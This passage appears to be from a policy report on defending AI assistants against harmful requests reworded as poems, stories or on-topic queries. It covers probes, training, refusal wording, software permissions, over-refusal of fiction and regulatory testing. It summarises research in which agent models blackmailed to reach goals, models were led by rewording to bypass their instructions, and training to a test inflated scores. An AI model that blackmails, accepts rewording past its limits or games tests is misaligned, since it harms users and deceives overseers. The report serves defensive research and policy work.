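The probe may be particularly useful against unusual wording. The models that Chua and colleagues tested showed a strong harm signal for reworded requests only once they were writing the reply. A probe that runs throughout can still cut the reply off at that point. Cunningham and colleagues do not report results by register, so it is unknown whether this works for verse.

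These classifiers also cover only weapons. A similar filter for self-harm would be much harder to build, because a reply can encourage a vulnerable user without containing any forbidden information. Rewriting requests in neutral language could cover more subjects, but Panda and Rai did not measure how it affects harmless messages.

### Training that carries over

Filters don't change how the model itself behaves. Ideally, a developer would train the model to behave consistently even in registers not included in training.

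Some training does carry over to very different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models worked as agents and could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the sample replies also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

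In a quite different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice had the same effect as 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial, and when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each reply to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

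These results concern an agent's choices, not the wording of requests. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the question of register, Kutasov and colleagues kept a set of harmful requests fixed but gave them more varied system prompts and added descriptions of tools the model did not need. Training on these produced a small but significant improvement on the dilemmas. A developer could similarly train on each request in several registers and test on a register left out of training.

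That test is worth running because the evidence that the training works is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles had benefits that survived later training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results in which a model scored about the same on realistic tests whether its training documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic and was assessing the company's own methods, seven months after the study by Kutasov and colleagues.

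Once a developer has found a register in which an assistant behaves less safely, fixing the problem may be fairly easy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including compliance with attacks on safeguards. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. But the agents needed a benchmark to improve against, and for most registers someone would first have to write one.

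### Leaving out the stock refusal

The wording of the refusals in the training data also affects how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split sample refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They trained small open models on both parts or on the reason alone, then tested them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound alarming. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

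| Model and training replies | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statement and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B, statement and reason | 49 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 75 | 77 | 4 | 6 |

False refusals fell sharply in both models, but the causes may differ. Averaged over the two test sets of each kind, Llama's sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.8 to 2.1, while Mistral's fell from about 2.6 to 2.4, which suggests that Mistral mainly became more likely to answer. These values are uncertain because the models answered so few harmful requests. On four harder benchmarks, which include attacks on safeguards, both models gave slightly fewer harmful answers when trained on reasons alone.

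Kim and Kim think that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial cues, such as alarming words. If they are right, training on reasons might also help with harmful poems, which often lack those words, but they did not test this. Training on reasons does not make an assistant more expensive to run, so a developer risks little by trying it.

### Keeping an assistant to its subject

Companies that use someone else's model often want an assistant that does one job, so they usually list permitted and forbidden subjects in the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 20 open-weight models with 21 system prompts, each for a single purpose such as booking medical appointments. The test used 3,351 exam questions on other subjects, asked first plainly and then reworded to sound like part of the assistant's job.

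On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and 71% of the reworded ones. A reworded question at the cleaning-products shop might present a school arithmetic problem as a query about an order. A judge model found that about 98.6% of the rewordings preserved the content, so changes in meaning explain little of the increase.

Good results on plain questions did not predict good results on reworded ones. The largest Qwen3 model refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the reworded ones. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 76% of the reworded questions, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

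Lei and colleagues improved the results by adding prompts that directed the model back to its instructions or to the user's actual question. The first kind raised Llama 3.3 70B's performance by 41%, and the second raised performance by up to 23% across the model families. A deploying company can add both kinds with little effort and without the developer's help.

An off-topic arithmetic answer does no harm, and the company's main cost is generating it. The results matter more if the company relies on the same kind of instruction for something important, such as preventing the assistant from approving refunds over £50.

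### Permissions outside the model

A limit on refunds belongs in the shop's software. When a customer asks for a refund in a sonnet, the assistant sends the software a structured request containing an order number and an amount, because it can't move money itself. The software checks that the order belongs to the logged-in account, that the customer has returned the goods and that the amount is no more than £50, then pays or declines. It doesn't receive the sonnet, so the wording can't get the customer more than £50, even if it leads the assistant to request £60.

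For this to work, the software must get its facts from a source that the conversation cannot change. If the assistant fills in a field called "manager approved" because the customer said so, the outcome depends on wording again. This can easily happen. In the hackers' logs that Cisco Talos analysed, models often accepted a user's claim to have permission, which software that required a signed authorisation would not have done.

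Even with permissions in place, a persuasive customer might get a £40 refund that the shop's staff would have refused, because the software allows refunds of that size. Permissions control the assistant's actions and access to data, but not what it writes from its own knowledge. They also take engineering work and make the assistant somewhat less flexible, since a customer with a good case for a £60 refund has to wait for a person.

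A developer has to change the model to put a similar limit on its knowledge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research on confining knowledge that has both good and bad uses to particular modules of a model, which the developer can switch off. If the separation is complete, no wording of a request can recover the knowledge in a module that is off. Removing knowledge after training seems less dependable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A developer should therefore not count unlearning as an architectural constraint without testing it.

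### The cost to writers

Making assistants wary of all poems and stories, the crudest answer to harmful ones, would affect a great many people. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Heavy users account for much of this. The conversations came from people who used a special website and agreed to share their data, so the proportion among ordinary users could be quite different.

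Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, a third of them involve fiction, and 1 in 10,000 of those is an attempt to disguise a harmful request. If the assistant refuses one more in every hundred harmless stories, it turns away about 3,300 people and stops at most 33 harmful requests.

A narrow classifier refuses far fewer requests for fiction. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the collection that Gupta and colleagues used. Even if all of the refused conversations were fiction, and fiction made up only a third of the collection, the refusal rate for fiction would have been 0.3%. This is only a rough upper limit, because the two teams may have used different parts of WildChat.

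OpenAI and Anthropic both make room for fiction in their published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec permits erotica and extreme gore only in appropriate contexts, which can include creative work. The limits are stricter for users under 18 and apply even to requests presented as fiction. Under *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on how Claude should behave, Claude should weigh the value of creative work against the risk that someone could use the information to do harm, for example when a writer wants to depict a crime realistically. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always follow the constitution.

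A model can often help with fiction safely by checking whether a passage would still be dangerous outside the story. For example, a novel can show a murderer poisoning a rival with cleaning products without giving quantities. A few thriller writers would lose some technical accuracy, which seems acceptable. This test doesn't help when a distressed user writes about a character's suicide, because the danger is to the user.

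### What regulators can ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and concentrates on four risks: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

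For those risks, the code calls for scientifically rigorous, reproducible evaluations in which evaluators try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. Companies should also test whether people can get round their safeguards, which must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. Testing with harmful requests written as poems would fit this description well, but a company could meet the requirement with other attacks and does not have to report results for each register. Failures like those alleged in the self-harm lawsuits fall largely outside the four main risks.

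The code also lets a company skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. But Fable 5.1 gave more harmful replies to reframed requests than Fable 5 did, so a company can't know that a newer model is as safe until it has tested both models on reworded requests.

Regulators and corporate customers could ask for results by register, because an overall average can hide a serious weakness. If 95% of a test is in prose and draws unsafe replies 2% of the time, and the other 5% is in verse and draws them 40% of the time, the overall rate is

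$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%$$

which looks reassuring. The report should also give false refusals and missing replies for each register, with and without the outer filters. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed why the last comparison matters, since the filters had concealed a decline in the model's own refusals. Companies should repeat the test whenever they change the model, the filters or the standard system prompt.

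Computers can collect and label most of the replies, so most of the human work is checking the judge model. About 325 human labels per register, roughly 250 on safe replies and 75 on unsafe ones, would be enough to estimate typical error rates to within about five percentage points. For three registers, at two minutes a label, that is about 33 hours of work. Checking dangerous technical answers would take longer and need experts.

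Regulators could also test finished products covertly, as GAO did, but with many more attempts per product. Whoever runs the tests should keep some of the requests secret, perhaps including all those written in one register. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like those in a test can improve the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere, and the test then no longer detects the problem.
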